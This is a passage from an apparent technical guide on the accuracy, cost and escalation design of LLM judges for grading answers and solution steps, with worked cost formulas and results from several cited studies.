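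The two judges' gains were similar on very easy problems, on very hard problems and on the output of strong solvers. It would be easy to conclude that the small judge is good enough for all three. However, the gains there were about 0.1 or less for both judges, so neither improved the solver's success rate by more than about ten points. The judges were similar where judging helped little, for a different reason in each case:

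- **Easy problems.** There is little left to gain. If a solver is right 95% of the time, even a perfect judge can add only five points.
- **Hard problems.** Extra ability didn't produce better verdicts. On mathematics problems that the models solved 20% to 30% of the time on average, Qwen3-32B succeeded about 60% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of around 70% as judges.
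- **Strong solvers.** Both judges accepted most of the wrong answers.

Only the first case suggests that the cheap judge is adequate, and even then only if the developer accepts the few errors that remain. In the other two, paying for GPT-4o would not have provided an adequate judge either.

Between the extremes, judging accuracy rose almost linearly with the judge's own ability to solve the problems. The benefit of a stronger judge can change sharply with difficulty. GPT-4o was barely more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest group of problems, but it was clearly more accurate on a group classed as hard, where it also substantially improved the solver's results. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing both judges' balanced accuracy on a labelled sample and choosing the smaller model if the difference is small. This is a sensible way to choose between judges, but the decision to use one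 at all should depend on how much it improves the solver's results.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a newer comparison, has the same ambiguity. It tests recent models, including GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, at default and low reasoning effort. Accuracy on its classification task was 96.5% at default effort and 96.4% at low effort. On the ambiguous items, it was 64.2% and 64.5%. Extra effort made almost no difference in either case, but a developer could rely on the judge's decisions only in the classification task.

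#### Estimating difficulty without labels

Success rates require known answers, so Zhou and colleagues also tested a substitute. They sampled eight answers to each problem from a 3-billion-parameter model and measured how much the answers disagreed:

Difficulty = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …) / log 8

Each p is the share of samples that gave a particular answer. The score is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if all eight differ. If six samples answer 50 to the rectangle problem and two answer 72, the score is about 0.27. The main findings on difficulty held with this estimate. The estimate would mislead a developer when the small model keeps making the same mistake, because agreement on a wrong answer makes a problem look easy.

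#### Where a strong judge did help

GPT-4o helped most with weak and mid-strength solvers, whose errors are common and easy to detect. On 181 fairly easy math problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before filtering and by 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

On the same problems, Qwen3-4B had a success rate of 93.8% alone and 95.4% with GPT-4o as its judge, about the same as GPT-4o alone (95.2%). GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens to judge an answer and 482 to write one. So a strong model can sometimes be more useful as a judge than as a solver, although here it raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by only 1.6 points.

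A judge's value also depends on whether it comes from the solver's model family. Lu and colleagues tested 21 models as judges on nine kinds of task and found that models gained least from judging their own answers and most from judging those of other families. Better solvers accepted more of the wrong answers written by themselves or other models in their family. Larger judges were more accurate overall, but they didn't reliably accept fewer wrong answers. Paying for a larger judge from the solver's own family could therefore be a poor use of money.

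All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and current models would easily solve many of the hard problems. The thresholds are out of date, but the arithmetic still applies to problems that a current solver rarely gets right.

### Turning the judge's reasoning on and off

So far "stronger" has mostly meant a more capable model. The early evidence for strengthening a judge by adding reasoning instead came from *JudgeBench*, the test of choosing between two complete answers. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built its 350 pairs by sampling GPT-4o repeatedly on hard questions and matching a right answer with a wrong one. A judge saw each pair in both orders and was marked correct only if its two verdicts favoured the right answer overall.

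GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with a better one. The team describes this as close to guessing, though a judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would score only 25% under the two-order rule. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 70.6% at low effort, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. The small model that Subramanian tested beat all of these scores when it used reasoning, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

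Two of the findings agree with the later work. Models were usually about as accurate at judging answers as at solving the same problems, although they were better at judging in mathematics and better at solving in code. Pairs of answers from a stronger solver were also harder to judge. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers instead of GPT-4o, GPT-4o's score as a judge fell from 56.6% to 53.9%, even though it was no longer judging its own work.

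#### Gains in mathematics and code

*Reasoning Is Not Free* tested Qwen3 judges with reasoning on and off. The judges chose between two answers on JudgeBench and two broader test sets, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Reasoning raised average accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4-billion one, and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8-billion one. Reasoning also used about 19 times as many tokens with the smallest model and just over six times as many with the other two.

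Most of the gains were in mathematics and code. In safety and knowledge, reasoning helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy, which is why the paper goes on to propose a router that switches reasoning on selectively. Its case studies suggest three patterns:

- **Reasoning helps when the judge has to check something.** One pair of answers depended on counting the factors of 7 in a product. The judge without reasoning preferred the more detailed answer, which had miscounted the contribution of 49. With reasoning, it calculated 7 + 1 = 8 and chose the right one.
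- **Reasoning is redundant when the difference is obvious.** One answer attributed the colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. The judge chose correctly in both modes.
- **Reasoning hurts when the judge brings in irrelevant considerations.** On a medical question with several options, the judge with reasoning fixed on details about tuning forks and vibration, decided that these were the main issue, and chose the wrong answer.

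The third case is weaker evidence than it seems. Without reasoning, the judge chose the right answer partly because that answer was more detailed, the same preference that had misled it in the mathematics example. A few selected cases can't show how often each pattern occurs. The prompt for the non-reasoning mode also asked for a short explanation before the verdict, so the comparison isn't between reasoning and no reasoning at all.

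#### A more favourable result for reasoning

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reach a more positive conclusion in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, using three small Qwen3 models as judges on RewardBench. They showed the judges every pair of responses in both orders. The table gives accuracy without thinking, then with it.

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
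| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0% → 83.0% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 47.8% → 48.1% | 51.5% → 70.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5% → 93.0% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 65.8% → 86.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1% → 96.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% | 84.2% → 87.7% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

For the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking raised the average by 10.5 points and used 1.82 times as much computation as the basic judge. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt instead raised it by only 4.5 points and used 8.16 times as much computation as the basic judge. The second figure may overstate the computation needed, because the examples are the same for every judgment and a developer who stores the processed text and reuses it would need much less.

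The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both find large gains on tasks that require checking and small gains on safety. On safety, a written rubric worked better than thinking for the two larger models in Jayarao and colleagues' study, and it raised the 4-billion-parameter model to 95.3%. The team's explanation is that judging safety means applying a policy, so the judge benefits more from knowing the rules than from thinking longer.

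The resource-use figures look further apart, at 1.82 times for one 4-billion-parameter judge and 6.25 times for the other. The first measures all computation, including reading two long answers, which both modes must do, while the second measures tokens. Commercial providers usually charge more for output than for input, so the lower figure probably understates the difference in a developer's bill.

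Reasoning doesn't make every cheap judge reliable. Even with thinking, the smallest model scored below 50% on hard chat and safety. It gave no usable verdict on 7.0% of the hard-chat comparisons and 4.3% of the safety ones. If those failures counted as wrong, it was right on almost exactly half of the rest, about what guessing would achieve.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), weaker judges became much less consistent on the harder problem set when they had to answer without an explanation, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly. This suggests that written reasoning matters less to a model that already judges well, although consistent judgments are not necessarily accurate.

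Jayarao and colleagues also counted how often the thinking and non-thinking modes of the 4-billion-parameter judge were right on the same items. On ordinary chat, both were right 93.4% of the time and both wrong 2.1% of the time, so thinking was mostly unnecessary. On hard chat, both were right 56.3% of the time, only the thinking mode was right 22.5% of the time, and both were wrong 17.3% of the time. These counts separate the items where thinking helps from those where both modes fail, which a difference in average accuracy can't do.

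### What carries over to single steps

All of these experiments judge whole answers. The acceptance formula also applies to steps, with p as the share of steps that are correct, but its results need to be interpreted differently because even a flawed solution may consist mostly of correct steps. That puts step judging near the top row of the first table, where the two judges seem almost equal.

Small differences between judges add up over a long solution. Suppose a solution has 20 independent steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the judge's mistakes are also independent. If the weak judge accepts all 20 steps, the chance that they are all right is about 56%, compared with 80% for the strong judge. False alarms also add up, so the weak judge would accept every step of a flawless solution only 12% of the time, and the strong judge 36%. Mistakes in real solutions are not independent,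 so the figures will differ, but a gap of two points per step can matter.

Problem difficulty may have less effect on the value of a stronger judge when the judge is grading individual steps. A judge that can't solve an olympiad problem may still be able to check a line of algebra in the solution, so the difficulty of the step probably matters more than that of the problem. This applies mainly to judging whether a step is correct. To judge progress without a reference solution, the judge has to know where the argument should go, which is closer to solving the problem.

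The effect of solver strength probably carries over more fully, because a judge that checks only whether each step follows from the last will accept every step a strong solver derives from an early mistake.

Reasoning also helped the judges in Fan and colleagues' tests on agent steps, but usually by less than in the pairwise studies. One possible reason is that the pairwise judges saw a right answer beside a wrong one, and comparing the two can help a judge see where to look. A step judge usually sees only one attempt.

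A step judge also has to read the solver's reasoning, which can be persuasive. In one test in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), a Qwen3-8B judge accepted 63.8% of answers when it saw only the answer and 93.6% when it also saw the reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 54.6% to 41.2%. The published figures imply that it rejected about 43% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and only 9% with it. That judge was assessing the final answer, and instructions to check each step might make it more critical. But a cheap judge that does well on bare answers could do much worse on the reasoning behind them, so a developer should test it on the kind of text it will judge.

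## Choosing model size, reasoning effort and escalation within a budget

Judging steps takes many more judgments than judging finished answers, so it helps to estimate the bill before choosing a judge. The formula is

Cost = judgments × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The judge's input is everything it reads, including the problem, the criteria and the prefix, and its output is everything it writes, including its reasoning. An output token usually costs several times as much as an input token. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list, prices GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

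A larger model raises the price of both input and output tokens, while a higher reasoning effort raises only the number of output tokens. Which adds more to the bill depends on the judge's ratio of input to output tokens.

### Paying to reread the same text

Suppose a solution has K segments of equal length and the judge scores every prefix in a separate request. It reads one segment in the first request, two in the second and K in the last, so the total number of segment readings is

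1 + 2 + … + K = K(K + 1) / 2

Prompt caching makes the repeated readings cheaper. The provider stores text it has already processed and charges less when a later request begins with the same text. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.6, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, sets the price of storing text at 1.25 times the normal input price and the price of rereading it at a tenth. The judge stores each segment once and rereads stored segments K(K − 1)/2 times in all, so the cost in full-price readings is

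1.25K + 0.1 × K(K − 1) / 2

| Segments | Whole solution in one request | Every prefix, no caching | Every prefix, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 44 |
| 55 | 55 | 1,540 | 217 |

Storing a segment adds 25% to the normal price of reading it, and each reuse saves 90% of that normal price, so caching saves money from the first time the judge rereads the text. The stored text has to come first in the prompt and stay identical, so the problem, criteria and earlier steps should go at the start and the question about the current step at the end. GPT-5.6 keeps stored text for at least 30 minutes, but if a developer sends all the prefixes at once, nothing may be stored yet when the later requests arrive.

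The terms also change between models. For GPT-6.2, a later version of OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists rereading at 5% of the input price and 12-hour storage at 2.5 times the input price. It also lists discounts of 30% for eligible background requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% for those that can wait up to eight. These discounts suit a developer labelling training data overnight.

Even with caching, the input for judging 55 prefixes costs about four times as much as the input for reading the whole attempt once. Wang and colleagues tried three designs for judging computer-use agents. The first made a separate request for every combination of step and subgoal, or about 500 requests for an average attempt, before any follow-up questions. The second made one request per step and included a record of which subgoals the earlier steps had targeted. This needed far fewer requests, but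 they had to run in order, which was slow. In the final design, the judge reads the whole attempt and labels every step in a single request.

A single request can't guide a solver that is still working, and the judge sees how the attempt turned out before labelling the early steps, which could influence its labels. It also limited Wang and colleagues' choice of judge. One request could contain hundreds of screenshots and take up 500 megabytes, and only the GPT-5.6 models accepted it. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about request size, image count or text length.

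### What more money bought on OSWorld-Pro

*OSWorld-Pro* has 305 tasks with 2,814 subgoals and about 67,000 human labels. Its judges give every step the four labels described earlier: targeted subgoal, feasibility, progress and completion. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results for three of the six effort settings they tested. Scores are macro-F1 out of 100, and each cost is the total for all 305 tasks.

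| Judge and effort | Target | Feasible | Progress | Complete | Average | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, none | 90.4 | 58.9 | 53.6 | 81.2 | 71.0 | $9.53 |
| Luna, medium | 95.6 | 57.3 | 47.6 | 84.6 | 71.3 | $9.90 |
| Luna, maximum | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 | 75.7 | $15.45 |
| Terra, none | 93.3 | 65.2 | 67.6 | 82.8 | 77.2 | $95.36 |
| Terra, medium | 94.9 | 67.4 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 76.2 | $98.89 |
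| Terra, maximum | 97.6 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 | 80.9 | $155.04 |
| Sol, none | 94.5 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 | 74.8 | $188.99 |
| Sol, medium | 96.8 | 64.1 | 68.1 | 91.3 | 80.1 | $198.52 |
| Sol, maximum | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 82.0 | $249.60 |
| Human reviewers | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | 95.4 | – |

At maximum effort, Luna and Sol differ by only one point on completion and three points on feasibility. Both come within about four points of the human reviewers on completion, so Luna may well be adequate for that label at a sixteenth of the price. Both are about 30 points behind the reviewers on feasibility, so paying more for Sol still doesn't give a developer a usable label.

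Progress is the only label on which the larger model is clearly better. At maximum effort, Sol leads Luna by 22 points but still trails the reviewers by 19. Given how often the human labels are "yes", tossing a coin would score roughly 50, so Luna's score of 52.8 makes it nearly useless for judging progress.

These results fit the two definitions of progress from earlier. Luna can count completed subgoals fairly well, a task much like Fu and colleagues' count of reference points. Deciding whether a particular click moved the agent forward is harder and needs a stronger judge than any in this test.

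#### Effort helped some labels and hurt others

More reasoning helped most on the completion label. Raising Sol from no reasoning to low effort added about $4 to the total cost and raised its completion score from 67.8 to 86.8. Going from low to maximum effort cost another $57 and added 7.5 points. Without reasoning, Sol did worse than Luna on this label, so paying for the largest model and turning reasoning off to save money would be a poor choice.

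Luna scored highest on progress with no reasoning. Its score fell from 53.6 to 46.4 at low effort and recovered only to 52.8 at the maximum. Sol and Terra also dipped at the lower settings but ended higher than they started. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small reasoning allowance may cut the model's thinking short, while a model that doesn't write out its reasoning is unaffected. They didn't test this explanation. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists medium as the default effort, but on this test Luna and Terra had lower progress scores at medium than with no reasoning.

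On feasibility, maximum effort lowered the scores of both larger models, Sol's from 67.5 to 61.9 and Terra's from 65.2 to 62.0. The human annotators called the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases. Sol did so in 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort, so more reasoning made its judgments more optimistic. Feasibility is also partly a matter of opinion. If an agent can't find a menu option, the option may not exist, or it may be in a submenu the agent hasn't opened. Progress has similar borderline cases, such as an edit that adds a feature to a program but introduces a bug.

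#### How far to trust the comparison

Wang and colleagues score the judge on subgoals, feasibility, progress and completion, in that order, and count each label only on steps where the judge got all the earlier ones right. This stops one mistake from counting several times, but each judge's completion score then comes from a different set of steps. Luna is often wrong about progress, so its completion score of 93.3 leaves out many steps that Sol's 94.3 includes.

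A second measure is how often the judge was right about whether the agent had completed each subgoal by the end. Luna was right for 91.2% of subgoals, Sol for 94.1% and the human reviewers for 95.6%. Luna therefore made about 50% more mistakes than Sol, a larger difference than the completion scores suggest. The extra mistakes would probably be tolerable when tracking a model's average performance, but less so when deciding which single attempt to keep.

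The average column can also mislead. Wang and colleagues observe that Luna at maximum effort roughly matches Terra at low effort (75.7 versus 75.6 on average) for a sixth of the cost. But Luna is 13 points better on completion and 8.5 points worse on progress, so the two are interchangeable only for someone who cares about the labels equally. Developers should compare judges on the label their project will use.

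The team ran each judge once, after early experiments showed that average scores varied by no more than 0.6 points between runs. Gaps of a point or less are therefore weak evidence. All three judges also come from one model family, so the results don't show whether a cheap model from another company would have the same trouble judging progress.

### Why reading costs more than thinking here

The judges read an average of 144,566 tokens per task, including a screenshot for every step. Over 305 tasks that is about 44 million input tokens. At the listed prices, Sol's bill at maximum effort divides like this:

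- Input: 44.1 million tokens × $4 per million = $176
- Output: 3.66 million tokens × $20 per million = $73

At maximum effort, Sol read twelve times as many tokens as it wrote, so input tokens made up 71% of the bill even though each output token costs five times as much. With no reasoning, input tokens made up 93%. Sol wrote nearly six times as much at maximum effort as it did without reasoning, but the total bill rose by only 32%.

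On a task like this, raising the reasoning effort costs little compared with using a larger model. The reverse can be true when the text is short, as with Grayzel's written proofs, where higher effort quadrupled the cost of running Gemini. A developer can tell which case applies by running the judge on a few examples and comparing the input and output charges.

When input accounts for most of the cost, shortening it saves more than limiting the reasoning. Lowering the resolution of screenshots or summarizing the early steps might do this, but either could remove the detail that reveals a mistake. Wang and colleagues calculated every cost at the lowest price band. OpenAI doubles the input price for requests that count as long context, so the longest attempts could cost more than they calculated.

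#### Prices move faster than judges do

The cost gap between Luna and Sol depends heavily on the date. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, Luna cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, while Sol cost $5 and $30. At those prices, the token counts from *OSWorld-Pro* would have cost $77 with Luna and $330 with Sol, a ratio of about four to one. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut Luna's price by roughly 80% at the end of July. Sol later got a promotional discount, which brought the ratio to sixteen to one. The discount was due to end on 30 November, and GPT-6.2 Sol costs half as much per token as the discounted GPT-5.6 Sol.

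The judges' accuracy was the same throughout. It is therefore worth recording token counts along with the bill, so that costs can be recalculated after a price change without repeating the experiment.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a stronger judge

A developer doesn't have to use one judge for everything. In escalation, a cheap judge goes first and a stronger one takes over when the first verdict is doubtful. The average cost per case is

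Cheap judge's cost + share escalated × strong judge's cost

At maximum effort, Luna costs about $0.05 per *OSWorld-Pro* task and Sol about $0.82. Running Luna on every task and escalating 20% to Sol would cost 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.82, or about $0.21 per task, roughly a quarter of the cost of using Sol for all of them. Escalation stays cheaper than using Sol alone until about 94% of tasks are escalated.

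Escalating only 20% of tasks easily saves money, but choosing the right 20% is harder. Picking tasks at random would raise the share of subgoals judged correctly only from Luna's 91.2% to 91.8%, at four times Luna's cost. Escalation is worthwhile if the doubtful cases contain most of Luna's mistakes and the stronger judge gets those cases right. Wang and colleagues did not test such a combination, so its accuracy at $0.21 is unknown.

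Step judges read whole attempts, so a single doubtful step can send an entire attempt to the stronger judge. Suppose each of 55 steps has an independent 5% chance of looking doubtful. At least one step will then look doubtful in 94% of attempts, and a rule that escalates any attempt with a doubtful step would save nothing. Real doubts probably cluster in the same attempts, which would lower the figure. Asking Sol about only the doubtful step saves little, because Sol still has to read the whole attempt, and reading alone costs about $0.58. A better rule would set the threshold for the attempt as a whole, or show the stronger judge only the part it needs.

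The developer also needs a measure of the judge's uncertainty to decide when to escalate. Wang and colleagues' judges returned only labels, without probabilities. One option is to run Luna three times and escalate when the verdicts differ. If 20% of tasks are escalated, this would cost about $0.32 per task, or $0.27 if caching makes the second and third runs cheaper.

### Setting the threshold

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a way to choose how confident a judge must be before a developer accepts its verdict. Their method comes with a guarantee. If c is the judge's confidence and λ is the threshold, then

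P(verdict agrees with people, given that c ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

The developer chooses α, the tolerated rate of disagreement, and δ, the accepted chance that the guarantee fails because the labelled sample was unlucky.

Finding λ requires a calibration set, a sample of cases with human labels. The procedure starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how many of the accepted verdicts disagree with the labels. It then calculates the highest true disagreement rate that is plausible given that count. If this upper bound is at most α, the procedure lowers the threshold and repeats these steps. It keeps the last threshold that passed before the first failure.

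Suppose α and δ are both 10% and the judge has accepted 100 calibration cases. If it disagreed with people on five of them, the upper bound on its disagreement rate is about 9.1%, so the threshold passes. With six disagreements, the bound is just over 10% and the threshold fails. The bound is higher than the observed rate because a judge's disagreement rate can be lower on a small sample than it would be over many cases.

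Jung and colleagues also tried picking the threshold from the observed disagreement rate alone, without the margin. With GPT-4 judging pairs of summaries and a target of 90% agreement, this version met the target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Their full method, with GPT-4 as the last of three judges, met it in 90.8%.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

If even the strongest judge isn't confident, the system gives no verdict. On the summaries, the three judges together gave verdicts on only 55.7% of cases. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers, they gave verdicts on 63.2% with a target of 85% agreement. The guarantee doesn't apply to the remaining cases. A developer filtering training data can discard those cases, but one who needs a label for every step has to pay a person or accept a weaker standard.

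The guarantee is also an average over accepted cases, so a judge that is right about almost all the algebra could meet a 90% target while getting most of the geometry wrong. The calibration cases have to resemble the ones the judge will see later. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some chatbots and judged answers from others. The method still met its target more than 90% of the time and accepted slightly fewer cases. A change of subject or task could hurt performance more.

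The usefulness of the threshold depends on the confidence measure. One way to assess the measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones. Mistral-7B, the cheapest of the three judges, scored 0.457 on one dataset when its confidence was the probability it gave to its own verdict.

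Jung and colleagues improved on this by simulating several annotators. They showed the judge a few examples of one annotator's preferences, asked for a verdict, repeated this with examples from other annotators and averaged the probabilities. Mistral's AUROC rose to 0.632. But simulating five annotators takes five calls per judge, which made the whole system cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once on the Chatbot Arena data. The extra calls added very little, since the system with one simulated annotator still accepted 60.9% of cases and cost 0.66 times as much as asking GPT-4 once.

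### Newer tests of escalation

The judges in that study are long out of date. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe. In its tests, Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra at low effort.

They judged pairs of complete answers and asked for something different from agreement with people, which was that the combination should be at most two points less accurate than GPT-6 alone. For each labelled pair, they recorded d = 1 if only the combination was right, −1 if only GPT-6 was right and 0 otherwise. A threshold passed if

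mean of d − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of labelled pairs. In one sample of 100 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, which looks acceptable. But the left-hand side came to −0.043, so the rule rejected that threshold and chose 0.95.

The table gives accuracy on pairs the team did not use to choose the threshold. PPE is a set of answers to mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following questions. The team chose the thresholds for the first two rows with an earlier, less cautious rule, and those for the last two with the rule above.

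| Test pairs | Jev alone | Jev, then GPT-6 | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Cost compared with GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, GPT-4o's answers | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, Claude's answers | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

The combination matched or nearly matched GPT-6 on every set, but it saved the most where Jev was already good. On the last set, nine out of ten pairs went to GPT-6 and the saving almost disappeared. Escalation should work this way when the first judge is weak, because spending more is usually better than accepting bad verdicts. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an extreme case in which an open decision model agreed with the strong judge on only 34% to 66% of items. The escalation rule sent between 92% and 100% of items to the strong judge,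 so the developer would have paid for both judges while using almost none of the first judge's verdicts.

Jev did well when it could find the verdict in the text, but badly when it had to work something out. It was within three points of GPT-6 at checking a final answer against a reference, but trailed by 14 points on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. This suggests first trying such a model on matching reasoning steps to a reference solution, and expecting to escalate many more steps when there is no reference. The study didn't test judging single steps or agents' actions, so this needs checking.

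#### About 100 labels, from the right source

To estimate how many labels are needed to choose a threshold, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples from their data. When they relied on the observed loss alone, the chosen threshold broke the two-point limit in 40% to 50% of draws, however many labels they used. With the cautious rule and about 100 labels, it broke the limit in about 5%. Choosing a separate threshold for each dataset brought this below 1%.

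Separate thresholds matter because a threshold chosen from a mixed sample can improve results on one kind of task and worsen them on another. In one test with GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the team chose a threshold from 96 pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. That threshold gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench. A developer who judges both algebra and code should label examples of each and set a separate threshold for each.

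### When the cheap judge is confidently wrong

Escalation can't correct the cheap judge's confident mistakes. If the cheap judge accepts "So w = 6" in the rectangle example with a probability of 0.97 and the threshold is 0.9, the step never goes to the stronger judge.

Li and colleagues found two situations where this happened often. In the first, the wrong answer was longer or more elaborately formatted than the right one. When Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 7.9% of these pairs, compared with 1.5% of pairs where the better answer was more elaborate. With a threshold of 0.9, the combination was one point less accurate than GPT-6 on pairs where the worse answer was more elaborate. Raising the threshold to 0.99 closed that gap but sent 76% of the pairs to GPT-6. A solver's reasoning is often long and fluent, so a step judge could easily have the same problem.

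Results were worse in the second situation, where the team asked Jev and two GPT models to detect false claims in general responses without a reference to compare them against. All three agreed with the human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, but their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. Jev's AUROC was 0.498, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. No confidence threshold helps in that case, and neither GPT model would have been an adequate fallback.

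Calibration offers some protection against confident mistakes if the labelled sample contains them. The procedure will then set a stricter threshold, which raises the developer's costs. Otherwise, it will accept the wrong verdicts and its results will show no problem. Developers can guard against this by also checking a small random share of the confident verdicts. In the *OSWorld-Pro* example, sending Sol 5% of the tasks that Luna would have settled alone adds about $0.03 per task.

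People should do some of that checking. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that three inexpensive language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, so a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. These shared errors also limit how much escalation can improve accuracy. Starting with Jev and escalating to those models was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight. But on seven of the nine datasets, a combination that matched the best language model cost less than half as much.

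### Deciding before any judge has run

A router chooses a judge for each case before either judge has read it, so the developer pays for only one verdict. If a strong judgment costs six times as much as a cheap one and half the cases need it, a router costs 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.5 cheap judgments per case, while escalation costs 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. When the strong judge costs sixteen times as much, the saving is proportionally smaller. But a router can't use the cheap judge's confidence in its verdict, which is useful information for making the choice.

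The router that *Reasoning Is Not Free* proposes, called RACER, decides whether a Qwen3 judge should reason before its verdict. It receives a numerical summary of the question and the two answers. Its basic objective is

Maximise average accuracy, subject to average cost ≤ C

where a judgment without reasoning costs 1 and C is the budget. During training, the method puts a price on cost and adjusts it. If the router exceeds the budget the price rises, and reasoning has to promise a larger gain in accuracy to be worth choosing.

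A router trained on one kind of case can overspend on another. Suppose reasoning costs 3.4 times as much as a direct verdict in the training data, and the average budget per case is twice the cost of a direct verdict. The router can use reasoning on about 42% of cases. If reasoning costs 4.7 times as much on new cases and the router uses it equally often, the average cost rises to about 2.5 times that of a direct verdict. A router can also underspend. If it was trained where reasoning costs 11.2 times as much, it learns to use reasoning on only a tenth of cases, and on the same new cases it leaves unspent most of the budget beyond the cost of direct verdicts.

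RACER prepares for such changes by training for the worst case among all datasets that are similar enough to the training data. In practice, it gives more weight to the examples that cause trouble:

Weight for accuracy ∝ exp((r̄ − r) / τ)

Weight for cost ∝ exp((c − c̄) / τ)

Here r is 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a wrong one, c is the cost, and r̄ and c̄ are their averages. A lower τ makes the training more pessimistic. A wrong judgment counts about 2.7 times as much as a correct one at τ = 1, and about 7.4 times as much at τ = 0.5.

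#### Results under a change of data

The researchers tested changes in both directions, using the same cost ratios as above. When they moved from expensive cases to cheaper ones, every version stayed within the budget, and the version with extra weight on wrong judgments was the most accurate. When they moved from cheap cases to more expensive ones, the version with extra weight on costly examples stayed within the budget but was less accurate than the basic router. Protecting against overspending can therefore reduce accuracy, so a developer with a flexible budget may not want it.

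On data like its training data, RACER matched or beat constant reasoning at about half the cost. On three benchmarks it had not trained on, it did better than choosing at random how often to reason. The table compares its accuracy on those benchmarks with that of earlier routers at a budget of 4, with each router's average cost in brackets.

| Judge | RACER | M-IRT | RouteLLM-MF | RouterBench-KNN |
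|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.2% (3.6) | 71.6% (3.4) | 69.4% (3.8) | 71.3% (2.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.8% (3.4) | 84.3% (2.7) | 84.7% (3.4) | 84.1% (2.5) |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.0% (3.9) | 88.9% (3.4) | 88.2% (4.1) | 86.8% (2.6) |

RACER was the most accurate router for every judge, by about half a point to one point over the next best. Some of that lead comes from using more of the budget than routers such as M-IRT, which used less with every judge. The fairest comparison is with RouteLLM-MF on the 4-billion-parameter judge, where both routers cost 3.4 and RACER was 1.1 points more accurate.

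That is a modest gain for the effort. The researchers trained the router on about 40,000 labelled comparisons and ran the judge on each of them in both modes, whereas Li and colleagues set their thresholds with about 100 labels per dataset. RACER chooses between only two options, and the researchers warn that preparing for very large changes makes it too reluctant to use reasoning. Most developers would do better to start with a simple rule, such as using reasoning for mathematics and code, where it helps most, and to train a router only if they have a very large number of judgments to make.

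### Panels of small judges

A panel combines verdicts from several cheap judges on every case. Three Luna verdicts on an *OSWorld-Pro* task would cost about $0.15, less than a fifth of the price of one Sol verdict. But when Rao and Callison-Burch took the median verdict of several judges in each of their test conditions, no panel was significantly more accurate than its best member.

Voting let Grayzel's proof graders trade missed errors against false alarms, so a panel can be useful when one kind of mistake matters more than the other. Split votes can also be used to identify doubtful cases, so that only those go to the stronger judge. For a label like progress, where Luna scores barely better than chance, the money would be better spent on a different judge.

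## How judges err and how to test one on labelled steps

Panels and escalation can't correct a mistake that all the judges make. Judges err in several recognisable ways, and a stronger judge reduces only some of these errors. A developer can run a simple check for most of them before paying for a stronger judge.

### Order and length

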